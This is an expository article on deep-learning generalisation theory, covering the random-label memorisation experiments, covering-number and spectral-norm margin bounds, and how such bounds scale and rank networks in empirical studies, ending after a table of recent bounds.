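# Why gradient descent finds neural networks that generalise, and why uniform convergence bounds do not explain it

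## The puzzle of networks that can memorise yet still generalise

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them until the function reproduces a collection of known examples. The network is useful only if it also gives right answers on new examples, which is called generalisation. Statisticians have had a theory of generalisation since the early 1970s, which in its classical form ties good performance on new examples to limits on a model's flexibility. If a model could have reproduced any examples at all, its success on the ones it was given is weak evidence about how it will do on others.

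Modern neural networks are flexible enough to memorise their training data, yet they still generalise. Most research on why this happens concerns gradient descent, the method used to train them, and mathematical guarantees that a network will do well on new data.

### Parameters, loss and gradient descent

The running example comes from *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026). A shopper wants to use a mango's colour and softness to predict whether it is good. Colour is scored from 0 (dark green) to 1 (dark brown), and softness from 0 (rock hard) to 1 (mushy). Each mango is then a point in a square, and a classifier is any rule that marks part of the square "good". To find a rule, the shopper buys some mangoes, tastes them, and records each one's scores and whether it was good. These records are the training set.

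The simplest rule is a straight line across the square. It has three parameters: a weight for colour, a weight for softness and an offset. A neural network also takes weighted sums of its inputs, but it passes each sum through a simple non-linear function (often the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero) and repeats the process on the results through several layers. With enough parameters, the border between good and bad can bend, break into islands and eventually surround single mangoes.

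Training needs a measure of how badly the current parameters do. This is the loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs move away from the recorded verdicts. Unlike a plain count of mistakes, it changes gradually as the parameters change, so at any point it has a slope with respect to each of them. The list of slopes is the gradient. Gradient descent starts from random parameters and repeatedly takes a small step downhill:

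$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $f_\theta$ for the function they define, $x_i$ and $y_i$ for the measurements and verdict of the $i$-th mango, $m$ for the number of mangoes, $\ell$ for the loss on one mango, and $\eta$ for the step size, or learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) averages the gradient over a small batch of perhaps 128 examples at each step, and one full pass through the training set, batch by batch, is an epoch.

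The loss of a deep network has many valleys and plateaus where gradient descent could get stuck, so it is not obvious that training should work. There are proofs that gradient descent reaches a low loss under certain conditions, but as Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) point out in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, practical networks often violate these conditions and still generalise.

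### Training error, true error and the gap between them

The training error of a rule is the share of the training examples it gets wrong. Its true error is the probability that it gets a new example wrong, when that example comes from the distribution that produced the training data. Nobody can compute the true error directly, so practitioners estimate it with the test error, which is the share of examples kept out of training that the rule gets wrong. The generalisation gap is the true error minus the training error.

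A small gap between training error and true error does not make a rule accurate. A rule that calls every mango good will have about the same error on the shopper's mangoes as on all the others, and that error may be 40%. A low training error is not enough either. A rule could look up each mango's exact colour and softness in the shopper's notebook, return the recorded verdict if it finds a match, and otherwise answer "bad". Its training error would be zero, but its true error would be roughly the share of good mangoes on the stall.

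The theory assumes that the training examples and the fresh ones are independent draws from a single fixed distribution, and all the guarantees discussed here apply only to new data from that distribution. The shopper cannot rely on them at another stall, or at the same stall in a different season. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider the single-distribution assumption a substantial one about the uniformity of nature, but not the source of the puzzle, which arises even when the training and test examples come from one pool.

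### Uniform convergence

Suppose the shopper writes down a rule before buying anything. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, then bounds the difference between its error on the sample, $\mathrm{err}_S(f)$, and its true error, $\mathrm{err}(f)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $m$ examples,

$$|\mathrm{err}(f)-\mathrm{err}_S(f)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

For 1,000 mangoes and $\delta = 0.05$, the right-hand side is about 0.043, so the two errors differ by at most 4.3 percentage points in at least 95% of samples.

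Hoeffding's inequality cannot be applied in this way to the rule that training produces, as *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) explains. Each function has its own set of unlucky samples, on which its training error is misleading, and the inequality guarantees that each such set is small. But training chooses the function after the sample has been drawn, so for every sample it could end at a function for which that sample is unlucky, as the notebook rule always does.

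The classical remedy is to bound all the candidates at once. Let the hypothesis class $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of functions that the learning method could output: all straight lines across the square, say, or all functions that a given network can represent. Uniform convergence holds for $\mathcal{F}$, with accuracy $\varepsilon$ and confidence $1-\delta$, if

$$\Pr_{S}\Big[\,\sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\,|\mathrm{err}(f)-\mathrm{err}_S(f)|\le\varepsilon\,\Big]\ge 1-\delta$$

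The supremum, "sup", is the largest gap between training error and true error over the whole class $\mathcal{F}$. On a typical sample this gap is at most $\varepsilon$, so every function in the class has a training error within $\varepsilon$ of its true error. This holds for the function that training finds, however training uses the sample, because that function belongs to $\mathcal{F}$.

Uniform convergence requires $\varepsilon$ to be large enough for the worst function in the class, including functions that training would never reach. For a given sample size $m$, a richer class needs a larger $\varepsilon$. One common form of the bound grows like $\sqrt{p/m}$, where $p$ is the number of parameters. Once $p$ exceeds $m$, this bound is vacuous because it limits an error rate to something above 1. The parameter count is only a proxy for richness. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite the curves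 $\sin(\alpha x)$, which have a single parameter but can separate arbitrarily large sets of points in every possible way. Covering numbers, which treat functions that nearly agree as one, give a finer measure.

### The random-label experiments

By the 2010s typical image classifiers had far more parameters than training examples, but the class of functions they represented in practice might still have been small. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this possibility in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten categories such as dogs, ships and trucks, and replaced every training label with one drawn at random. A picture of a dog might be labelled "airplane" throughout training. They then trained standard networks by SGD with the same settings they used with the true labels.

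The table gives each network's accuracy when trained without any explicit method for reducing overfitting. Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, while the fully connected networks have no such structure.

| Network | Parameters | Real labels: training / test | Random labels: training / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0% / 85.75% | 100.0% / 9.78% |
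| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0% / 52.39% | 100.0% / 10.48% |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100.0% / 50.51% | 99.34% / 10.61% |

Each network memorised essentially all of the random labels and did no better on new images than guessing, which scores 10% on this task. The result was nearly the same on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. A larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels and classified 0.11% of the test images correctly. With real labels, the same network, again without explicit safeguards against overfitting, reached 99.53% accuracy on the training images and 59.80% on the test images.

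Zhang and colleagues report that fitting random labels lengthened training by only a small constant factor. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with a different convolutional network. For large training sets, reaching 95% training accuracy took about 10 passes through the data with real labels and 35 with random ones, though they ran each setting only once.

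Regularisers, which practitioners use to limit a network's flexibility, improve generalisation but don't fully explain it. Weight decay shrinks the weights at each step, dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and data augmentation adds altered copies of the images. Networks keep most of their test accuracy without these techniques. For example, Small Inception's test accuracy was 89.05% with weight decay and randomly cropped images, and 85.75% with neither. Weight decay also did not stop Inception and the fully connected networks from fitting random labels, though it did stop AlexNet.

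*Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* also proves that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and $2n+d$ weights can match any labels on any $n$ distinct inputs of dimension $d$. The construction projects the inputs onto a line, where they become $n$ different numbers, and gives each of $n$ hidden units a threshold just below one of them. In increasing order, the first input activates only the first unit, the second input the first two, and so on. One can therefore set the output weights in the same order, choosing each to correct the remaining error on the next input. For 50,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, this takes about 103,000 weights, less than a tenth of the number in any network in the table.

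### What the experiments rule out

In its usual form, the classical guarantee uses the same $\varepsilon$ for every distribution, so it must hold when the images are unchanged but the labels are random. With random labels, the trained Inception network has a training error of 0 and a true error of about 0.9, so $\varepsilon$ must be at least about 0.9 for 50,000 images, unless the sample is very unusual. The same $\varepsilon$ applies to real labels, where it is useless because the trained network's test error is only about 14%.

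Uniform convergence still gives no useful guarantee if it only has to hold for the distribution of real images and real labels. Suppose we split the 50,000 images into halves, keep the true labels on the first half, and give every image in the second half a wrong label. A network that can fit 50,000 random labels can presumably fit these too. Judged by the true labels, the resulting function has error 0 on the first half and error 1 on the second. But both halves are samples of 25,000 from the same distribution. If uniform convergence held with accuracy $\varepsilon$ for samples of this size, both errors would lie within $\varepsilon$ of the same true error, so $\varepsilon$ must be at least one half. The guarantee fails because the class contains bad functions that fit the data, whether or not training ever finds them.

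Rademacher complexity is a standard measure of this kind of flexibility. It measures how well the best function in the class can match random labels of plus and minus one, averaged over the labels. Error bounds include it as an added term, and Zhang and colleagues infer from the experiments that it is close to its maximum of 1 for such networks.

Counting only the functions that SGD can reach does not solve the puzzle, even though these might be far fewer than the network can represent. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that this smaller set still includes functions that memorise random labels, because SGD reached them. If the set were simple, the networks would have had a high training error on random labels, but their training error was low. This argument does not rule out a set that depends on the data, such as the functions SGD reaches when the labels are real. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues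 (2021) turned this into a test for theories in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, a republication of the original work. Under this test, a quantity that is the same for real and random labels cannot explain generalisation.

Researchers disagree about how much of learning theory fails along with the whole-class explanation. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that little of it does. A Gaussian process, a much older statistical model, also fits noisy CIFAR-10 labels perfectly and still generalises reasonably well, so the behaviour is not peculiar to neural networks. Wilson adds that bounds which give some functions in the class more weight than others are decades old and unaffected by the experiments. This seems right, but the one kind of explanation the experiments do refute is the kind most textbooks taught.

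The puzzle is sharpest for overparameterised networks, such as some image classifiers, which have room to store their training data. Large language models cannot memorise everything they are trained on. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found that language models trained on random strings could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 3.6 gigabytes, but one such model was trained on about 7 terabytes of text.

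### Two questions

The same network, trained by the same method, learns very different functions from real and random labels. Attri and Guth trained 20 networks from different random starting points on each kind of label. With real labels, the networks largely agreed about images they had never seen. With random labels, they agreed on the training images but increasingly disagreed on unseen ones, so their predictions there depended on the starting point.

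*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) gives a toy problem in which a model can fit its training data with or without generalising. Restated in terms of mangoes, each fruit has six measurements. Five record marks, each found on only one fruit, and the sixth is a ripeness score of $+1$ or $-1$ that always matches the verdict the model must predict. The model is a weighted sum of the six measurements, trained on four mangoes and tested on a fifth. It can fit the four exactly by putting a weight of 1 on each of their marks and ignoring ripeness, but it then gives the fifth mango a score of 0, which is no verdict. If it instead puts a weight of 1 on ripeness alone, it fits the four exactly and also gets the fifth exactly right.

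Gradient descent started from zero ends near the second. At every step, all four mangoes push the ripeness weight in the same direction, while only one mango pushes each mark's weight, so the ripeness weight grows four times as fast. Training stops at 0.8 on ripeness and 0.2 on each of the four marks, and the fifth mango is classified correctly. Without the ripeness score, the four mangoes have nothing in common, and gradient descent memorises them, as the networks did with random labels.

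One question is which sets of parameters are guaranteed to have low true error. In the toy problem, they are the settings with enough weight on ripeness. A separate question is why training ends in such a set when other settings fit the examples equally well. With six weights, it does so because shared features receive larger gradients. A preference of this sort that is not part of the loss is called implicit bias.

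For networks with a million parameters, research on why certain networks generalise has mostly been separate from research on why SGD finds them. Nagarajan describes the usual approach to the first question, which is to run SGD, look for a property that the trained network has, such as small weights, and prove a generalisation bound for all networks with that property. Such work typically leaves the question of why SGD produces the property to specialists in optimisation.

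## How a covering argument bounds the error, and how large the bounds are in practice

Hoeffding's inequality applies to one function fixed in advance. A proof that covers every network training might produce must also account for the number of candidates, which is harder because the set of networks is infinite and its members differ greatly.

### Counting the functions

Suppose the shopper writes down $N$ rules before buying any mangoes and will choose among them afterwards. For one fixed rule $f$, the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the sample flatters the rule by more than $\varepsilon$:

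$$\Pr_S\big[\mathrm{err}(f)-\mathrm{err}_S(f)>\varepsilon\big]\le e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$$

The probability of drawing a sample that is unlucky for at least one rule is at most the sum of the $N$ separate probabilities. This step is the union bound, and it gives

$$\Pr_S\big[\text{some } f \text{ has } \mathrm{err}(f)-\mathrm{err}_S(f)>\varepsilon\big]\le N e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the finite-class bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every one of the $N$ rules satisfies

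$$\mathrm{err}(f)-\mathrm{err}_S(f)\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln N+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

The bound depends on $N$ only through its logarithm, so doubling the number of rules adds only 0.69 to the numerator. We can therefore apply the bound to neural networks by counting the functions they can represent. A parameter stored in 16 bits has $2^{16}$ possible values, so a network with $p$ parameters can represent at most $2^{16p}$ functions, and $\ln N$ is at most about $11.1p$. The table uses $\delta=0.05$ and $m=60{,}000$, the number of training images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

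| Parameters | $\ln N$ | Bound on the generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,109 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 11,090 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 110,904 | 0.96 |
| 1,000,000 | 11,090,355 | 9.6 |

The bound is vacuous beyond about 10,800 parameters. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.10 for a million parameters would require about 550 million examples.

Some of this excess comes from the union bound, which adds up each function's probability of an unlucky sample as if no sample were ever unlucky for two functions at once. Two networks that differ only in the last bit of one parameter have almost the same unlucky samples, but the union bound counts those samples once for each network.

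### Covering an infinite class

A cover removes this double counting and also handles parameters that can take any real value. It is a finite set of functions such that every function in the class is within distance $\alpha$ of at least one function in the set. The covering number $\mathcal{N}(\alpha)$ is the size of the smallest such set.

Take a loss between 0 and 1, and call two functions close if their losses differ by at most $\alpha$ on every input. Let $f$ be any function in the class and $g$ the nearest member of the cover. Replacing $f$ by $g$ changes the training loss by at most $\alpha$ and the true loss by at most $\alpha$, and the finite-class bound applies to $g$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ in the class satisfies

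$$L(f)-L_S(f)\le 2\alpha+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\mathcal{N}(\alpha)+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

where $L$ is the true loss and $L_S$ the training loss.

Suppose each of the shopper's straight lines gives a mango the score $w_1\cdot\text{colour}+w_2\cdot\text{softness}+b$, with all three parameters between $-1$ and 1, and the loss never changes by more than the score does. Rounding each parameter to the nearest 0.01 moves the score by at most 0.015. Each parameter has 201 rounded values, so there are about 8.1 million rounded lines, and the natural logarithm of that number is 15.9. For 1,000 mangoes and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is $0.03+0.097$, or about 0.13, and it holds for all the infinitely many lines. A finer grid would shrink the first term and enlarge the second.

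*How DNNs Break the Curse of Dimensionality* (Jacot, Choi and Wen, 2024) gives a proof in which functions need only be close on average, rather than on every input. The proof compares a function's error on the sample with its error on a hypothetical second sample of the same size. Both samples come from the same distribution, so randomly swapping examples between them does not change the probabilities. The difference between the two errors therefore behaves like a sum of terms with random signs, which a relative of Hoeffding's inequality bounds. The proof then adds up the failure probabilities over the cover, as before, and shows that the error on the second sample is close to the true error.

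Most proofs for neural networks use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can match random signs. Twice the Rademacher complexity, plus a small term that depends on $\delta$, bounds the gap for every function in the class, and a cover bounds the Rademacher complexity in turn. Chaining makes this last bound much tighter. It uses a sequence of covers, each twice as fine as the last, and writes every function as a coarse approximation plus a series of corrections. The finer covers have many more members, but the corrections between them are smaller and so fluctuate less from sample to sample.

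Chaining can give a much smaller bound than a single cover. For many classes of networks with bounded weights, $\ln\mathcal{N}(\alpha)$ grows like $1/\alpha^2$ as $\alpha$ shrinks. The best single cover then bounds the gap by a quantity that shrinks like $m^{-1/4}$, while chaining gives $m^{-1/2}$ up to a logarithmic factor. For 60,000 examples, these rates are 0.064 and 0.004, ignoring constants and the logarithmic factor.

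### Margins

Two networks can give a picture nearly identical scores and still classify it differently if its top two scores, say for "dog" and "ship", are almost tied. Covering arguments for classifiers therefore replace the error with a loss that depends on the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. For a threshold $\gamma$, the ramp loss is 1 if the margin is zero or negative, 0 if it is at least $\gamma$, and falls linearly in between.

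The ramp loss is never smaller than the error, so a bound on the true ramp loss also bounds the true error. On the training set, the ramp loss is never larger than the share of examples with a margin below $\gamma$. Small changes in the scores cause only small changes in the ramp loss, and the larger $\gamma$ is, the coarser the cover can be. The drawback of a large $\gamma$ is that more training examples have a margin below it.

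Nagarajan explains that a margin is meaningful only relative to the size of the weights. Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten multiplies every margin by ten but changes no classifications, so a bound that depended on margins alone would improve tenfold for the same classifier. A valid bound therefore divides the margin by a measure of the weights' size that grows by the same factor.

### Errors that pass through layers

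Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, built a cover for a deep network one layer at a time. For each layer, the construction uses how finely the cover approximates the weights and the layer's Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. For a weight matrix $A_i$ this factor is the spectral norm $\|A_i\|_\sigma$, and for the ReLU it is 1.

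Let $X_i$ be the true input to layer $i$ for all the training examples, and $\hat X_i$ its approximation from the covers of the earlier layers. Choose a covering matrix $\hat A_i$ whose output on $\hat X_i$ is within $\varepsilon_i$ of that of $A_i$. If the non-linear function after the layer has Lipschitz constant $\rho_i$, then

$$\|X_{i+1}-\hat X_{i+1}\|\le\rho_i\|A_i\|_\sigma\,\|X_i-\hat X_i\|+\rho_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

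Each layer can increase the error it receives, and it adds its own. If each of a network's ten ReLU layers can double distances, an error in the first layer can be 512 times larger at the output, so the cover for that layer must be 512 times finer to compensate.

Maurey's lemma, a sampling argument, bounds the size of each layer's cover. Any weighted average of a collection of vectors is close to a plain average of only $k$ of them, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{k}$ however large the collection is. A matrix whose entries are limited in total size is a weighted average of very simple matrices, so a plain average of a few of them approximates it well. Counting the ways to choose these matrices bounds the size of the cover. The logarithm of that size grows with the squared size of the weights and the data, divided by $\varepsilon_i^2$, and only logarithmically with the dimensions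 of the matrix.

The first layer in the ten-layer example therefore needs a cover whose logarithm is about 260,000 times larger than if the later layers preserved distances. The sizes of the layers' covers multiply, so their logarithms add. Combined with chaining and the ramp loss, the construction yields the spectral-norm bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every network and every $\gamma>0$ satisfy

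$$\mathrm{err}(f)\le\big(\text{share of training margins}\le\gamma\big)+\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\|X\|_2\,R_A}{\gamma\,m}\ln W+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}\right)$$

$$R_A=\Big(\prod_i\rho_i\|A_i\|_\sigma\Big)\left(\sum_i\left(\frac{\|A_i^\top-M_i^\top\|_{2,1}}{\|A_i\|_\sigma}\right)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}$$

Here $W$ is the largest width, $\|X\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of the inputs, and $\tilde O$ omits constants and logarithms. The matrices $M_i$ are reference points fixed before training, such as zero. In this formula, $\|\cdot\|_{2,1}$ is the sum of the lengths of the rows of $A_i-M_i$, with one row for each unit in the layer. The number of parameters does not appear in the bound. Since $\|X\|_2$ grows like $\sqrt m$, the main term shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$, provided that $R_A/\gamma$ does not grow with the training set.

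The product of spectral norms is partly unavoidable. Bartlett and colleagues show that the Rademacher complexity of ReLU networks whose product is at most a given value is at least proportional to that value, so a bound that uses only the product cannot avoid depending on it. Earlier bounds were worse because they multiplied Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of squared entries). *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) shows that the number of examples these earlier bounds require grows like $r^L$ for $L$ layers when every weight matrix has spectral norm 1 and rank $r$, with all $r$ nonzero singular values equal. At rank 10, that is about 100,000 examples for five layers and ten billion for ten.

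Bartlett and colleagues tested their measure on an AlexNet trained with plain SGD on CIFAR-10, once with real labels and once with random ones. The unscaled margins looked alike in the two cases. After division by $R_A$ and the size of the data, the margins were clearly smaller for random labels, as expected if the network had learned a more complicated function. The Lipschitz constant kept growing during training after the gap between test and training error had levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed this growth. The measure therefore distinguishes real from random labels, which Zhang and colleagues require of any explanation of generalisation. The theorem applies to any network whose margins are large relative to its weights, but the paper does not explain why SGD finds such a network.

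### Chains of shallow networks

Jacot and colleagues replace the product of spectral norms with something smaller. They consider a chain of $L$ shallow networks, $f_\ell(x)=W_\ell\,\sigma(V_\ell x+b_\ell)$, where $\sigma$ is the ReLU, and call it an accordion network. Each shallow network has a wide hidden layer of $w_\ell$ neurons and passes far fewer numbers, $d_\ell$, to the next. In their experiments the layers alternated between 900 and 100 units. Splitting each middle weight matrix of an ordinary fully connected network into a product of two puts the network in this form.

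The proof measures the size of each shallow network by its $F_1$-norm. A single neuron of unit size is a function $w\,\sigma(v^\top x+b)$ with $\|w\|=1$ and $\|v\|^2+b^2=1$. The $F_1$-norm of $f_\ell$ is the smallest $s$ for which $f_\ell/s$ is a weighted average of such neurons. It is at most half the sum of the squared parameters, so weight decay tends to keep it small. The complexity measure of the whole network is

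$$R(\theta)=\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\mathrm{Lip}(f_\ell)\;\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{\|f_\ell\|_{F_1}}{\mathrm{Lip}(f_\ell)}\sqrt{d_\ell+d_{\ell-1}}$$

where $\mathrm{Lip}$ stands for the Lipschitz constant. The theorem concerns regression with the squared error, inputs of length at most $r$ and outputs of size at most $B$. Fix a limit on the $F_1$-norm and on the Lipschitz constant of each shallow network, and let $R$ be the value of the formula at these limits. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all networks within the limits satisfy

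$$\sqrt{L(f)}-\sqrt{L_S(f)}\le 14.6\,\sqrt{\frac{B\,r\,R}{\sqrt m}}\,(1+o(1))+7.4\,B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

where the term $o(1)$ vanishes as $m$ grows. If the training loss is near zero, the true loss shrinks like $R/\sqrt m$.

The widths $w_\ell$ do not appear in the theorem. Replacing one neuron by two identical copies, each with half the output weight, widens the hidden layer but changes neither the function nor its $F_1$-norm. To build the cover, the proof draws neurons at random from the weighted average, rounds their weights to a grid, and averages the rounded neurons. The number of draws depends on the $F_1$-norm and the desired accuracy, and the size of the grid depends on $d_\ell$ and $d_{\ell-1}$, so neither depends on the original layer's width. The errors then pass from one shallow network to the next, as in the construction of Bartlett and colleagues.

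The difference lies in the factor that multiplies them. A zigzag with $a$ teeth between 0 and 1 and slopes of plus and minus 1 never stretches distances, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. A shallow network needs a neuron for every turn, and its $F_1$-norm grows at least in proportion to $a$. Its weight matrices grow too, so a bound based on their spectral norms allows for much more stretching than the function produces. The function's own Lipschitz constant avoids this problem but is hard to compute.

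A wide accordion network can still memorise random labels. Its true error is then large, so by the theorem its $R(\theta)$ must be large too. The bound is therefore useful only for parameters with small $R(\theta)$. Jacot and colleagues show that such parameters exist when the target is a composition of smooth functions. One example is a function that depends only on the length of its input, since a network can compute the length first and then transform it. For such targets, the test error can shrink at a rate set by the hardest stage of the composition, without the usual slowdown for high-dimensional inputs.

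The proof of this assumes that the network is infinitely wide and that training reaches the global minimum of the loss plus a penalty on $R(\theta)$. Finding such a minimum is NP-hard even for a shallow network with a penalty on its $F_1$-norm, and the proof does not address whether gradient descent gets close to one.

### Five criteria

A bound can be true and still explain nothing. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, set out what a bound would have to do to explain why overparameterised networks generalise:

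- It is small, ideally below 1.
- It varies with width and depth as the generalisation gap does. In practice this often means that it shrinks as networks get wider.
- It applies to the network that SGD produces, without any modification or explicit regularisation.
- It grows with the proportion of randomly changed training labels.
- It shrinks as the training set grows, at the same rate as the gap.

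They knew of no bound that met even the first four together. The bounds that were below 1 on realistic tasks applied to a compressed or randomised version of the network, or to one that the researchers had optimised further to obtain the bound. Bounds for the original network were large and grew exponentially with depth.

### How the bounds change with more data

The last criterion looks easiest to meet, since even the crude parameter-counting bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$. Nagarajan and Kolter tested it on fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1,024, trained on MNIST by SGD with one example per batch. They stopped each run when the network classified 99% of its training examples with a margin of at least 10, so that networks trained on different amounts of data would be comparable.

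The test error fell as $m^{-0.43}$, so doubling the data cut it by about a quarter. The spectral-norm bound, and a closely related one by Neyshabur and colleagues, grew at least as fast as $m^{0.68}$, so doubling the data raised them by 60% or more. The bounds grew because the distance that the weights moved from their random starting point grew at least as fast as $m^{0.4}$, and the product of their spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to $m$. Together these more than cancelled the $1/\sqrt m$ in the formula. Using norms instead of the parameter count had therefore replaced one large number with others that depend on the amount of data.

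These exponents depend on the training setup. With 32 examples per batch, the bounds shrank as $m^{-0.23}$, more slowly than the test error, which fell as $m^{-0.44}$. With a single hidden layer of 50,000 units, the bounds shrank only as $m^{-0.066}$, while the test error fell at about $m^{-0.35}$. Smaller batches slightly lowered the test error at a fixed 16,384 training examples, but raised the bounds by about two orders of magnitude. The bounds still grew as $m^{0.48}$ when the threshold $\gamma$ was raised to the median margin, which half the training examples fall below.

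Nagarajan and Kolter attributed the problem to uniform convergence itself and constructed cases in which it provably fails. The measurements alone are less conclusive because they show only that particular norms grow.

Jacot and colleagues report that their own bound tracks the test error better. They generated data by composing two random functions, the first from 15 dimensions to 3 and the second from 3 to 20, and trained 12-layer networks on between 100 and 50,000 examples. The bound was about $10^7$ times the test error, but as the number of examples grew, it shrank at roughly the same rate. They found a similar pattern on MNIST and on WESAD, a set of readings from wearable sensors.

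The paper's bound was lower throughout than the earlier bounds it was compared with. When both functions were hard to learn, it also seemed to be the only one that shrank with more data, but the curves were noisy and the paper draws no confident conclusion from them. The Lipschitz constants were estimated from 100 random points, which can only underestimate them, so the plotted numbers are not strict guarantees. The networks were trained with weight decay, because the random starting weights otherwise inflate the measure, so this evidence does not meet the criterion of working without explicit regularisation.

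A bound that matches the slope of the error is useful for predicting how much additional data will reduce the error, but this does not make it usable as a guarantee. A bound that shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$ needs $10^{14}$ times as many examples to shrink by a factor of $10^7$.

### Ranking networks by their bounds

If a bound contains the right quantity, it should rank networks correctly even when its value is far too large. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested more than 40 candidate measures in this way in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. Their main experiment used 2,187 convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, covering every combination of three values for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser. They trained each network until its training loss reached 0.01 and discarded the few that did not reach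 it. Repeat runs and a second dataset brought the total to more than 10,000 networks and gave consistent results.

They scored each measure by comparing pairs of networks. A pair counts $+1$ if the network with the larger value also has the larger gap, and $-1$ if it has the smaller gap. The average over all pairs, Kendall's rank correlation, is 1 for a perfect ranking and $-1$ for an exactly reversed one. To guard against misleading correlations, they also computed a stricter score, which compares only networks that differ in a single setting and averages over the seven settings. A measure that tracked depth and was otherwise random would get 0.362 over all pairs but only 0.11 on the stricter score.

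| Measure | All pairs | One setting varied at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting point | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Size of the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Sensitivity to disturbed weights | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| The true gap with added noise | 0.714 | 0.487 |

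The spectral-norm bound tended to rank the networks backwards for all seven settings, most strongly for depth, where the score was −0.908. Deeper networks in this collection generalised better, but each extra layer adds another factor to the product in the bound. More dropout usually narrowed the generalisation gap but made the weights larger. The path norm, which combines the weights along every route from input to output, did much better, with positive scores for all seven settings. The best measure in the table is how large a change to the weights, relative to their size, is needed to raise the training error to 0.1. It is related to sharpness, and on the stricter test it did slightly better than the true gap with noise of two percentage points added.

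These results appear to contradict the AlexNet experiments of Bartlett and colleagues, in which spectral complexity closely followed the generalisation gap, but the two studies varied different things. Bartlett and colleagues changed the labels, and the measure detected memorisation. When Jiang and colleagues kept the real labels and changed the architecture and training, the same measure gave the better score to the worse of two good networks. They regard randomising labels as an artificial way to create differences in generalisation. But an explanation should pass both tests, and the spectral-norm bound passes the one on random labels but fails the one on width and depth.

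### Bounds from 2025 and 2026

Some recent bounds, including one by Ledent and colleagues, build on evidence that gradient-based training of deep networks tends to produce weight matrices of approximately low rank. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million entries, but about 20,000 numbers specify it if its rank is 10. For a network of width $W$ and depth $L$ whose weight matrices have rank $r$, the number of examples that Ledent and colleagues' bound requires grows like $WrL^2$, compared with $W^2L^2$ for a bound based on counting parameters.

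Real weight matrices rarely have exactly low rank, so the proof splits each one into two parts. It counts parameters for the directions in which the matrix acts strongly, and it controls the remaining weak directions by their size. A tunable exponent for each layer sets the balance between the two, and the theorem holds for all exponents at once, so one can choose the best after training. For a network of depth 5 and width 1,024 whose layers all had rank 10, $WrL^2$ would be 256,000, against 26 million for $W^2L^2$. Dividing 256,000 by 60,000 training examples and taking the square root still gives about 2, before the logarithms and constants.

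Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, look at the features instead, meaning the outputs of each layer on the training data. Their bound assigns each trained network its own complexity. Leaving out constants, logarithms and some technical conditions, it reads

$$L(f)-L_S(f)\lesssim\sqrt{\frac1m\sum_{l=1}^{L}(d_l+d_{l-1})\,d_{\mathrm{eff}}(l)}$$

where $d_l$ is the width of layer $l$ and $d_{\mathrm{eff}}(l)$ is the number of directions that the features entering the layer occupy to a significant extent. They call the exact version of the sum the Riemannian dimension. They measured it for networks with nine hidden layers trained on MNIST, most of whose layers shared a width that they varied from 64 to 4,096. The last column below divides the Riemannian dimension by 60,000 and takes the square root, which gives the bound before constants.

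| Width | Measured gap | Parameters | Spectral-norm measure | Riemannian dimension | Implied bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.021 | 6.0 million | $3.1\times10^{15}$ | 64 million | 33 |
| 512 | 0.019 | 8.4 million | $2.4\times10^{15}$ | 53 million | 30 |
| 4,096 | 0.021 | 115 million | $1.5\times10^{16}$ | 48 million | 28 |

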